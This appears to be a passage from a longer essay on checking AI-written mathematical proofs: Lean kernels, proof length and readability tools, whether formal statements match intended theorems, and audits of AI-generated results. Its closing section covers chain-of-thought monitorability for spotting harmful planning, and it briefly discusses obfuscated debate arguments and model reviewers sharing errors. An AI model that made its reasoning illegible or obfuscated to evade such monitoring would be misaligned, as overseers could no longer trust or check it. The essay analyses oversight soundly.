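Those savings change the earlier calculation of the best step size, which assumed that the reader checks every step. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on ten smaller ones, and the argument has six levels below the conclusion, so the lowest level has a million claims. A reader who follows one dispute to the bottom reads ten claims at each level, or 60 in all. The weaker reader needed 25 seconds for a one-inference step, and at that rate the 60 claims take 25 minutes, while the whole lowest level would take almost 7,000 hours. The writer can include as much detail as the strictest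 reader might want, because detail that nobody disputes takes none of the reader's time.

Lamport's numbered proofs are already structured this way, but their author has to write every level in advance. An AI system could instead write the details of a step when someone disputes it. This may be the only option for some arguments, since, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a version that people can judge may be too long for even an AI system to produce. However, a system that writes the details after someone objects can adjust them to fit the objection, so the reader needs a record of what the original step meant. The reader must also be able to judge the disputed step from its stated premises, without having read the rest of the argument.

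Someone also has to choose which step to dispute. A challenger who objects to everything wastes the reader's time, so Barnes and Christiano make debaters give up a few points each time they choose where to look next. A challenger's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that the argument is sound if the challenger could have found one, but almost no evidence if the argument is obfuscated.

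## Proofs checked by a computer kernel

Proof assistants check every step of an argument written in a formal language, so nobody has to choose which step to challenge. The steps are tiny, but authors rarely have to write them out and readers rarely have to read them.

### From script to proof term

In Lean, an author states a theorem and then writes a *script*, made up mostly of *tactics*, which are commands for building the proof. Lean runs the tactics and assembles a *proof term*, a derivation with every inference filled in. The kernel then checks the proof term against the rules of Lean's logic. Aryal points out that the tactics never reach the kernel.

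Here is one way to prove the odd-square theorem:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have h1 : n^2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by rw [hk]; ring
  have h2 : Even (k * (k + 1)) := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨m, by rw [h1, hm]; ring⟩
```

The second line uses the definition of "odd" to get a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. The two lines that begin with `have` correspond to steps 2 and 3 of the three-step version. The author proves `h1` by substituting 2k + 1 for n and calling `ring`, a tactic that proves algebraic identities. The author proves `h2` by citing a library theorem that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even. The last two lines write that product as m + m and conclude that n² − 1 = 8m.

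The version of this proof with the smallest steps used eight lines for the algebra in `h1`. Here the author writes only `ring`, and the tactic generates an even more detailed derivation.

The full proof term is too long to print, but Aryal gives a smaller example, a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. Without its one intermediate claim, the term is `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h1 h2)`. The inner part applies the library's transitivity theorem to the two assumptions, which gives a ≤ c. The outer part applies the theorem that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. The kernel only has to confirm that each theorem receives the kind of premise it needs.

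The same proof can therefore have large steps for the reader and far smaller ones for the kernel. Aryal found that one mathlib proof, which shows that a certain 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1, expands to about 562,000 steps because a tactic writes out the same pieces of reasoning many times. Automatic tactics wrote 32% of the steps in OpenAI's formal proofs and 9% of those in mathlib.

### Trusting only a small checker

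The *de Bruijn criterion* is the principle that a user of a proof assistant should have to trust only a small checking program. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who started Automath, an early proof-checking project, in the 1960s. Tactics can be long, complicated programs with bugs, and a language model may have written the script. If `ring` produced a faulty derivation, the kernel would reject it, so the bug would waste the author's time but could not get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel also had a fault. A user who distrusts the kernel can check the same proof term with a second kernel that someone else wrote.

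Soundness depends only on the kernel, but completeness also depends on the tactics and the author, because together they must produce a derivation the kernel will accept. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

Metamath, another proof assistant, takes the principle further by storing every inference in the proof file, so its checker never has to search for a proof. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) shows that large proofs are still practical in such a system if separate software does the searching beforehand.

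### How much longer formal proofs are

The *de Bruijn factor*, which de Bruijn called the "loss factor", is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it follows. In a passage quoted in *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017), de Bruijn put it at about 10 or 20 for Automath and observed that it stayed constant from the early chapters of a book to the later ones. The UniMath article gives about 4 as a common value for more recent systems and suggests that mathematicians might accept 2 or less.

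Measured factors vary widely, partly because some informal proofs leave out much more than others. *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) reports a factor of about 4 for both theorems. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) reports about 25, 21 and 13 for results from three papers, and attributes the high values to arguments those papers left unstated. A high factor can therefore result from large steps in the original proof rather than waste in the formal one.

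The length of a formal script also depends on the available library and tactics, and if these are good enough, the script can be shorter than the prose. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor below 1, although 53 of its 240 lines prove things that are not in the original paper. Other people had already formalised the background theory, and automation filled in many of the details.

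The method of counting also affects the result. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) gives a factor of 5.4 for the raw files and 3.3 after compression, which removes repetitive notation. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) compares 12,400 lines of formal text with an estimated 1,050 lines of informal text, a factor of 12, but gets 8.4 for the main proof of the first theorem alone. For the Metamath proofs, the estimates are 19.9 for Dirichlet's theorem and 7.67 for the prime number theorem. The factors are not really comparable, because the Metamath files contain every inference while the Isabelle files contain scripts.

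None of these figures measures how hard a formal proof is to read. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020), which reports a factor of at least 20 for one proof, notes that formal proofs can be more compact, which generally makes them less legible.

### Commands and statements

A much shorter Lean script for the odd-square theorem keeps the same first line and replaces the rest with four commands:

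```
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  use m
  linear_combination 4 * hm
```

The equation n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) does not appear in this version. The last command makes Lean multiply the equation `hm` by 4 and check that the goal follows by algebra, but neither `hm` nor the goal is written out in the text. A reader has to work them out or replay the script in Lean, which displays the current assumptions and goal after each command.

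A *declarative* proof states each intermediate result and its justification. Mizar has worked this way since the 1970s, and Isar, introduced in 1999, brought the style to the proof assistant Isabelle. Lean allows both styles, and the longer script above is largely declarative. If a software update breaks a justification in a declarative proof, the text still shows what the author was trying to prove at that point. In a command script, one failure can leave later commands acting on the wrong goal.

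Some evidence suggests that language models also benefit from having intermediate results written out. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite Lean proofs. Before prompting the model, it inserts the assumptions and goals into the script as comments. It scores how declarative a proof is by the share of commands that are `have` statements with an explicit claim. On one test set, adding the comments raised the average gain in this score from 9.2 to 16.7 points. This result concerns rewriting proofs, so it is only suggestive about checking them.

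### What counts as an obvious step

Declarative proofs still need a rule for how large a gap an author may leave between two statements. In 1981 the logician Martin Davis proposed calling an inference obvious if it uses each general premise at most once. "Socrates is mortal" follows obviously from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". Inferring a < d from a < b, b < c and c < d isn't obvious by Davis's definition, because it uses the transitivity rule twice. Most people would accept it at once, though. An inference that uses each of 30 premises once could also meet the definition and still baffle a reader.

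Piotr Rudnicki, who worked on Mizar, proposed a related definition in 1987 with a procedure for applying it. Such rules suit a checker because they limit how much it has to search, but they don't describe what people find easy.

Freek Wiedijk's *formal proof sketches* are Mizar proofs with many of their steps and justifications removed, so that they can follow a textbook proof almost line by line. Mizar can confirm that the statements in a sketch are well formed, and the only errors it reports are that some of them don't yet follow from earlier ones. An author can complete the proof by adding to the sketch without changing what is already there. Wiedijk thought that the appearance of formal proofs put mathematicians off. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) quotes his complaint that they "look like computer program source code".

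Automation can fill many of the gaps in a sketch. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, for example, sends a gap to several external theorem provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer suggests a short command that reproduces the proof inside Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the external prover.

### The cost of strong automation

A script that relies on powerful tactics can be short but slow to check. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its checking time. Their tool shortened a set of machine-written competition proofs by an average of 88%. The ratio of new to old checking time averaged about two because a few proofs became many times slower, but the average checking time still fell by 1.5 seconds. When the tool favoured methods of rewriting known to save time, checking became 30% faster on average.

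Scripts can also stop working when the library changes. Lu and colleagues took 194 proofs written for one version of Lean, along with shortened versions of them, and tried both on a version ten releases later. Of the originals, 140 still worked, compared with 166 of the shortened ones. But on another set of problems, more of the originals still worked, so shortening doesn't consistently make proofs more or less fragile. Human-written proofs break too. When Aryal moved the large Carleson project to a newer version of Lean, 222 of its 4,898 theorems no longer compiled.

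Some of these failures happen because library maintainers rename theorems, and others come from automation. A tactic that searches the library's current rules can behave differently after an update, even if the script names nothing that has changed. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) treats a proof's length, the computation needed to check it, and its compatibility across versions as separate properties, which seems right.

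Strong automation can also remove the explanation from a proof. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that some shortened proofs replaced a faster method with a brute-force check of every case. The remainder test for odd squares has the same weakness.

### Filling in the placeholders

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave out part of a proof and still check the rest. A model can therefore write an outline in large steps and fill in the gaps later. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang et al., 2022) described an early system of this kind, which used a language model to turn an ordinary-language proof into a formal outline and left the gaps to an automatic prover.

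Gu and colleagues used a similar method to produce training data. One model turned written solutions into outlines, usually of 2 to 10 steps, and the researchers made each step a separate theorem. After they removed the trivial ones, about 307,000 theorems remained, and another model proved 145,000 of them.

*From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that brings in a mathematician when automation fails. MathEye prompts a language model for a complete Lean proof and replaces the parts that fail with `sorry`. If the error persists, it replaces the larger block around the failed part. It then identifies the claims that would complete the proof if confirmed, and presents them to the mathematician in ordinary notation.

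In one example, Lean rejected the model's proofs that f(0) = 0 and that the integral of f′ from 0 to x is f(x) − f(0). Instead of these two facts, MathEye presented the person with the claim they were meant to support, that f(x) equals the integral of f′ from 0 to x. It estimated that judging this one larger step would take the person 2 units of effort, compared with 3 for the two smaller facts together.

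MathEye completed 28 of 30 problems from graduate-level mathematics exams. Five AI systems working without human help completed 9 between them, even with up to 20 minutes to revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. Asking about every gap would have taken 416 questions, but choosing which questions to ask reduced this to 187. The mathematics students who answered them took a median of about three minutes per problem.

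The comparison is uneven because only MathEye had human help. More importantly, when a student answers "yes", the claim enters the proof as an assumption. Lean then confirms that the theorem follows from the assumptions, so the result is only as reliable as the students' answers, and calling it fully verified is an overstatement. The students only had to say whether they could prove each claim, and they averaged about 31 seconds per question. The study reports no error rate for their answers, so the three minutes are not a cost of checking in the sense used here. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone understood the finished proofs.

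### Tools that shorten machine-written proofs

Training a model only to produce proofs that Lean accepts does not reward short proofs. According to Gu and colleagues, one AI system's proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was 4,357 lines long and had 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

ProofOptimizer first deletes commands that have no effect. A small language model then generates many shorter versions of the proof, Lean checks them, and the tool starts again from the shortest one that passes. The table compares ProofOptimizer with ImProver and Lean Refactor. ImProver measures length in commands, and the other two measure it in tokens.

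| Tool | Proofs | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| ImProver | Human-written, from textbook exercises to research | 21% |
| ProofOptimizer | Machine-written, miniF2F competition problems | 88% |
| ProofOptimizer | Machine-written, PutnamBench competition problems | 57% |
| Lean Refactor | Machine-written, miniF2F | 88% |
| Lean Refactor | Machine-written, PutnamBench | 70% |
| Lean Refactor | Research projects in Lean | 20–34%, depending on the project |

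The large reductions are compatible with Aryal's finding that OpenAI's formal proofs waste little space. Aryal compared each proof with a version that used the same reasoning but better intermediate claims, whereas these tools can replace the reasoning altogether. The proofs also came from different AI systems.

Shorter proofs are often faster to check. After shortening, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs in Gu and colleagues' test ran at least 10% faster, though a few became much slower. When the tool minimised an estimate of checking work instead of length, no miniF2F proof required more work than its original.

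All of these gains were measured automatically, so they don't show whether people can check the rewritten proofs more easily. ImProver's developers warn that a model could raise the declarative score by adding `have` statements that the proof never uses. They nevertheless present the same scores under the heading "Readability" on their website, *ImProver Aggregate Results*.

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to optimise proofs for length, number of separate subproofs, and number of library theorems named. On research-level proofs, the model removed an average of only a third of a command per theorem. The count of named theorems is a doubtful guide to readability, because the model can improve it by calling a general-purpose tactic that uses the same theorems without naming them. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they didn't study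 which versions the maintainers of Lean libraries prefer.

Other projects deal more directly with structure. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) reorganises generated proofs into modular parts, and *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) covers how much a reader has to remember.

A tool that only minimised length would select the four-command proof of the odd-square theorem over the version that states n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). A library can keep both, because Lean can confirm that they prove the same statement. It can use the faster script for routine checking and show readers the one with the intermediate results.

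## What people must still read after a machine check

A kernel can't check *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the intended theorem. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, therefore advises mathematicians who use AI to formalise their papers to learn to read Lean statements. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers formalised by AI, includes a notice that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to confirm that the statements match the originals.

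The *audit surface* of a machine-checked result is the part that a person must still read. This is mainly the statement and any definitions in it that nobody has vetted.

### Proving the wrong theorem correctly

Here are two statements about colouring maps so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

- ∃ k, ∀ map, k colours are enough for the map.
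- ∀ map, ∃ k, k colours are enough for the map.

In the first statement, a single number of colours works for every map, and the four colour theorem shows that 4 is enough. In the second, the number can depend on the map, so a map of 200 countries can have 200 colours, and the proof takes one line. A kernel would accept a correct proof of either statement, whichever one the author intended.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a case from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture that equal balls can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. In Flyspeck's theorem, the density of a packing within radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a critic, Scharf, pointed out that this c may depend on the packing, whereas the intended theorem uses the same c for all packings. The weaker version is still enough for the usual conjecture, which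 concerns the limit as r grows, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing. But it gives no usable bound for a container of a particular size, since c could be enormous.

A slip can also make a statement too strong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it, and the failed attempts would probably expose the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak causes no such failures, because the mistake only makes the proof easier.

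### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is very long, but people need to check only a small part of it themselves. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that its 17 million lines of Lean fill 175,187 files and contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. The final theorem uses a one-line definition of the hypothesis that was already in mathlib. The definition states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes. The only odd part is the exclusion of 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it one.

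The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement answers four questions that Buzzard had asked on 12 November about AI-generated Lean code in general.

| Question | What the communities reported |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It is mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
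| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs matched the theorem with a separate copy of the statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. |

Only the first question requires a person to read any mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have written that definition to suit the proof.

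Compiling is routine for small projects but not for large ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until the company provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third check guards against a change of definition. A large library could contain a proof of something easy that has been named `RiemannHypothesis`. The communities therefore put the genuine statement in a file that imports only mathlib, and used two programs to compare it with what Alpöge's library proves. One was Comparator, which the Lean project had launched in June 2026.

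The fourth check deals with faults in Lean itself, which are a real possibility because Lean's developers had published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel that August. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked the whole export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

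The sources differ on whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the export. The communities list it among the programs that did, while Maier reported on 22 November that the kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the export. By then, four independently written kernels had accepted the proof.

Sutherland's checks cover four more theorems, including the generalised hypothesis. "Generalised" here means only that the same statement holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Mathematicians sometimes use the term for broader families of functions, so a reader who saw only the headline could easily assume that the proof covers those too.

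### A formal proof and a five-page paper

Anthropic's December 2026 result on the invariant subspace problem has a formal proof and a short paper. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, maps into itself some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude found an operator that doesn't. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

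The audit surface is again small, but readers must check that the statement specifies a Hilbert space. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace exist on Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a formal statement that asked only for a Banach space would be an old theorem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rewrote the statement using only mathlib's terms and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The audit also removed the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. This shows that the condition makes a difference to the theorem, but it doesn't by itself establish that the formal statement matches the original problem.

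The paper and the Lean code differ, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes a separate document in which Anthropic lists the differences. For example, the paper and the code construct the operator as different kinds of limit, and one estimate in the code has a factor of two that the paper lacks. The Lean check therefore doesn't cover every line of the paper. A mathematician has to check the differences, which is manageable with five pages and a list.

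Without such a list, readers may wrongly assume that a formal proof certifies the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result that OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof released with the result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can still be true, but the kernel never checked the written argument.

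Sometimes the formal code doesn't state the main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked by Lean" would be at fault.

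### Why a short statement can take days to check

OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results came with 20.6 MB of formal proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the files containing only the statements came to 55.6 KB, or one byte for every 379 bytes of proof. Someone checking whether the formal statements match the claimed results would have to read about as much text as a 9,000-word article.

These files contain 218 local definitions, which support 38 theorem statements. Many people have already examined and used the definitions in mathlib, so a reader can rely on that scrutiny. Nobody has done this for a local definition, so the reader must compare it with the standard one, even if the concept is familiar. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points, has 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP.

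If each comparison took a specialist two hours (an invented figure), the 218 definitions would take 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks. The file on Connes's rigidity conjecture is only 223 lines long, but its 22 definitions would take 44 hours. Checking them also requires someone who knows both Lean and von Neumann algebras, and few people do.

One of its definitions, that of property (T), shows why. A group has *property (T)* if it satisfies a certain condition on all the ways it can act on Hilbert spaces. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and this definition considers only Hilbert spaces at the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction matters. It looks harmless for countable groups, because testing the condition on Hilbert spaces of countable dimension is enough, and those have copies at every level. But a reader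 who didn't know that could not tell from the text whether the restriction was harmless.

The length of a formal proof is therefore a poor guide to how much work people still have to do. The table compares five statements, using figures from Buzzard, Sutherland, Go Check Yourself, and Kallel and El Louadi.

| Statement | What a reader must compare with the usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line, in terms that mathlib defines |
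| Invariant subspace problem | A short statement, in terms that mathlib defines |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture (OpenAI) | 223 lines, with 22 local definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib |

The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the proof's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable evidence against omissions, since leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that accidentally covers too many groups, since such a definition would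 only make the theorem easier to prove.

Writers can reduce this work by using mathlib's definitions where they exist, or by giving a proof, which the kernel can check, that a local definition is equivalent to mathlib's. Where mathlib has no definition, someone has to add one and others have to examine it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) favours a large formal library but warns that building one hastily is more likely to do lasting damage than good.

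Kallel and El Louadi argue that no formal check can fully establish that a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, someone must first write the question formally, and then check whether that version is faithful to the original. They take the idea from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made a similar argument about computer programs in 1988. The argument shows that the last comparison has to be informal, but not that a person must make it. A language model can also read a definition and a textbook and judge whether they agree. OpenAI's records list the August proofs as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that OpenAI relied on this kind of judgement. Readers would need to know how often the reviewing model misses a mismatch, and especially whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the definitions.

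If people have to make the comparison, their time limits how many results anyone can rely on. If experts have *H* hours available each month and each audit takes *a* hours, they can audit at most *H/a* results a month. A field with 200 spare expert hours a month and 40-hour audits could audit five results a month, even if AI systems produced hundreds.

### The Connes dispute and the audit of the August release

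Connes's rigidity conjecture concerns infinite groups with property (T) in which every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite. Each of these groups has an associated von Neumann algebra, which, according to the conjecture, determines the group. OpenAI's August result is an infinite family of different groups that all give the same algebra, which would make the conjecture false.

Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the condition on conjugacy classes. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and other commentators found what looked like an error in the critique's group theory. Kallel and El Louadi add that the critique appeared to be machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people decided who was right by asking language models.

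Kallel and El Louadi treat the dispute as evidence that a kernel check can leave a result's meaning unsettled, but their own findings suggest the opposite for this objection. They report that the formal statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. They say the disagreement is about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups OpenAI constructed, but a kernel would reject a lemma applied to a group it didn't cover. If the definition is standard and the kernel is sound, the objection could succeed against the written proof but not the formal one. Doubts about the other 21 definitions would be a better reason for caution.

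By September there was separate evidence that the conjecture is false. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cites independent work by Zhou, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to construct two different groups with the same algebra. Two groups are enough to refute the conjecture. As of 10 September, nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. The audit's one report on this result found the main construction sound.

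Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the ten results and found no confirmed, substantive error in any main result. Their title slightly overstates this, because they assessed the reports rather than rechecking all ten proofs. The reports come from their own project, vary in depth, and in some cases may have involved AI. Several reviewers accepted parts of an argument without deriving them.

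Two of the results show how much a reviewer depends on the written text. In the proof about quantum games, a reviewer thought a probability had the wrong sense. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after someone looked at the original.

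The proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns shapes and the grid points inside them, had a more lasting problem because some of its analysis was too compressed to check. That led one reviewer to ask for minor revisions and another for major ones, but neither found a mistake. OpenAI's records show no gaps in the formal proof, so if the formal statement matches the conjecture, the missing explanation is a flaw in the paper but no reason to doubt the theorem.

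Later work supported some of the results without anyone checking them line by line. OpenAI had shown that the closest vector problem is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400). Song proved a stronger version, raising the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

### Whether someone has to read the proof

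In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use the proof. Nobody does this with long, unreadable computer verifications, so they thought these couldn't earn the same trust. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede also hold that unread proofs don't serve the purpose of proofs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof.

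Others think that a kernel check settles whether a theorem is true and that the explanation can come later. Hales, who led Flyspeck, puts the consistency and reliability of mathematics first in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought that extracting its ideas would take years. Even on Lipton's own blog, *the future of mathematics* (2020) remarked that the old argument had reversed and people were now asking whether mathematics should become more like programming.

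The evidence on correctness favours the second group. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but someone found a gap within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo posted a proof of the same claim in 2023, and Anthropic's counterexample contradicts it. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but about eight hours after it went online, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems. Experts can evidently spend a long time on a proof without settling whether it is right.

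Trusting a kernel is also an unusual appeal to authority, because the reader can repeat the check. Few people could referee the Riemann proof on paper, but anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can run con-leche on it in a few minutes.

The mismatches in Flyspeck, the Navier–Stokes release and the 38 October results support a narrower conclusion than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis drew. They show that someone must read the formal statement and compare the paper with the code, but not that anyone must read the formal proof.

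The critics have a stronger case about what mathematicians can do with a proof afterwards. One of the August results was a *non-sofic* group, a group that finite structures can't approximate in a certain sense. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used ideas from the proof to build new examples, which they could do only by studying it. An unread proof has more limited uses. Maier reports that people combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, but this required knowing only that the hypothesis was true. Nobody can yet reuse the Riemann proof's methods as others reused those of the non-sofic proof, since even Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument.

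Explanations have sometimes followed quickly. Alon and colleagues published their readable version of the unit distance counterexample on the day OpenAI announced it, and Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the invariant subspace construction within days. Both arguments were short enough for a few people to absorb. Alpöge expects mathematicians to greatly simplify the Riemann proof and plans to write it up, but the only prose version so far is the very long unpublished draft.

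## Whether raw reasoning traces help a checker

The developers of most of the strongest models release only summaries of reasoning traces, so when nobody has written a readable proof, a checker can't use the raw trace to learn how the argument works. Much of the evidence on whether traces help therefore comes from open models. Developers train these models mainly to reach correct final answers, and a trace can help a model do that even if the trace is a bad argument.

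### Whether readers can follow a trace

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The table paraphrases some of their examples, for a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

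| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Pythagoras's theorem to get √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| States only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gets 5 correctly, then rejects it for an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last trace gets full marks because the model still answered 5. Emmons and colleagues score only traces that end in correct answers, and they take nothing off for length or wrong turns, so a trace can get a perfect score without being a sound argument. This scoring suits their purpose, which is to let people notice when a model is planning something harmful, because the harmful reasoning only has to be readable somewhere in the text.

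On difficult problems, the reasoning traces of five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage. The scores fell as expected when Emmons and colleagues scrambled the traces or deleted steps. However, the rater was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can fill gaps that would stop a weaker reader. The researchers acknowledge that the rater's ability affects which steps it treats as necessary.

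People were less impressed by DeepSeek-R1's traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 people to rate traces for simple questions about who worked where and when. Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace and rated them out of 5.

| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
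| Summary of the R1 trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Short trace generated by rules | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, though numbers like 3.46 look more like averages. An earlier write-up, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports that the differences between the raw and rule-generated traces were statistically significant on every measure. The ratings show how easy people found the traces, but not whether they would have noticed an error. Unsurprisingly, people found the rule-generated traces easy, since those traces only named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact.

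Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of trace. Three of the models answered most accurately after training on the raw R1 traces, which people liked least.

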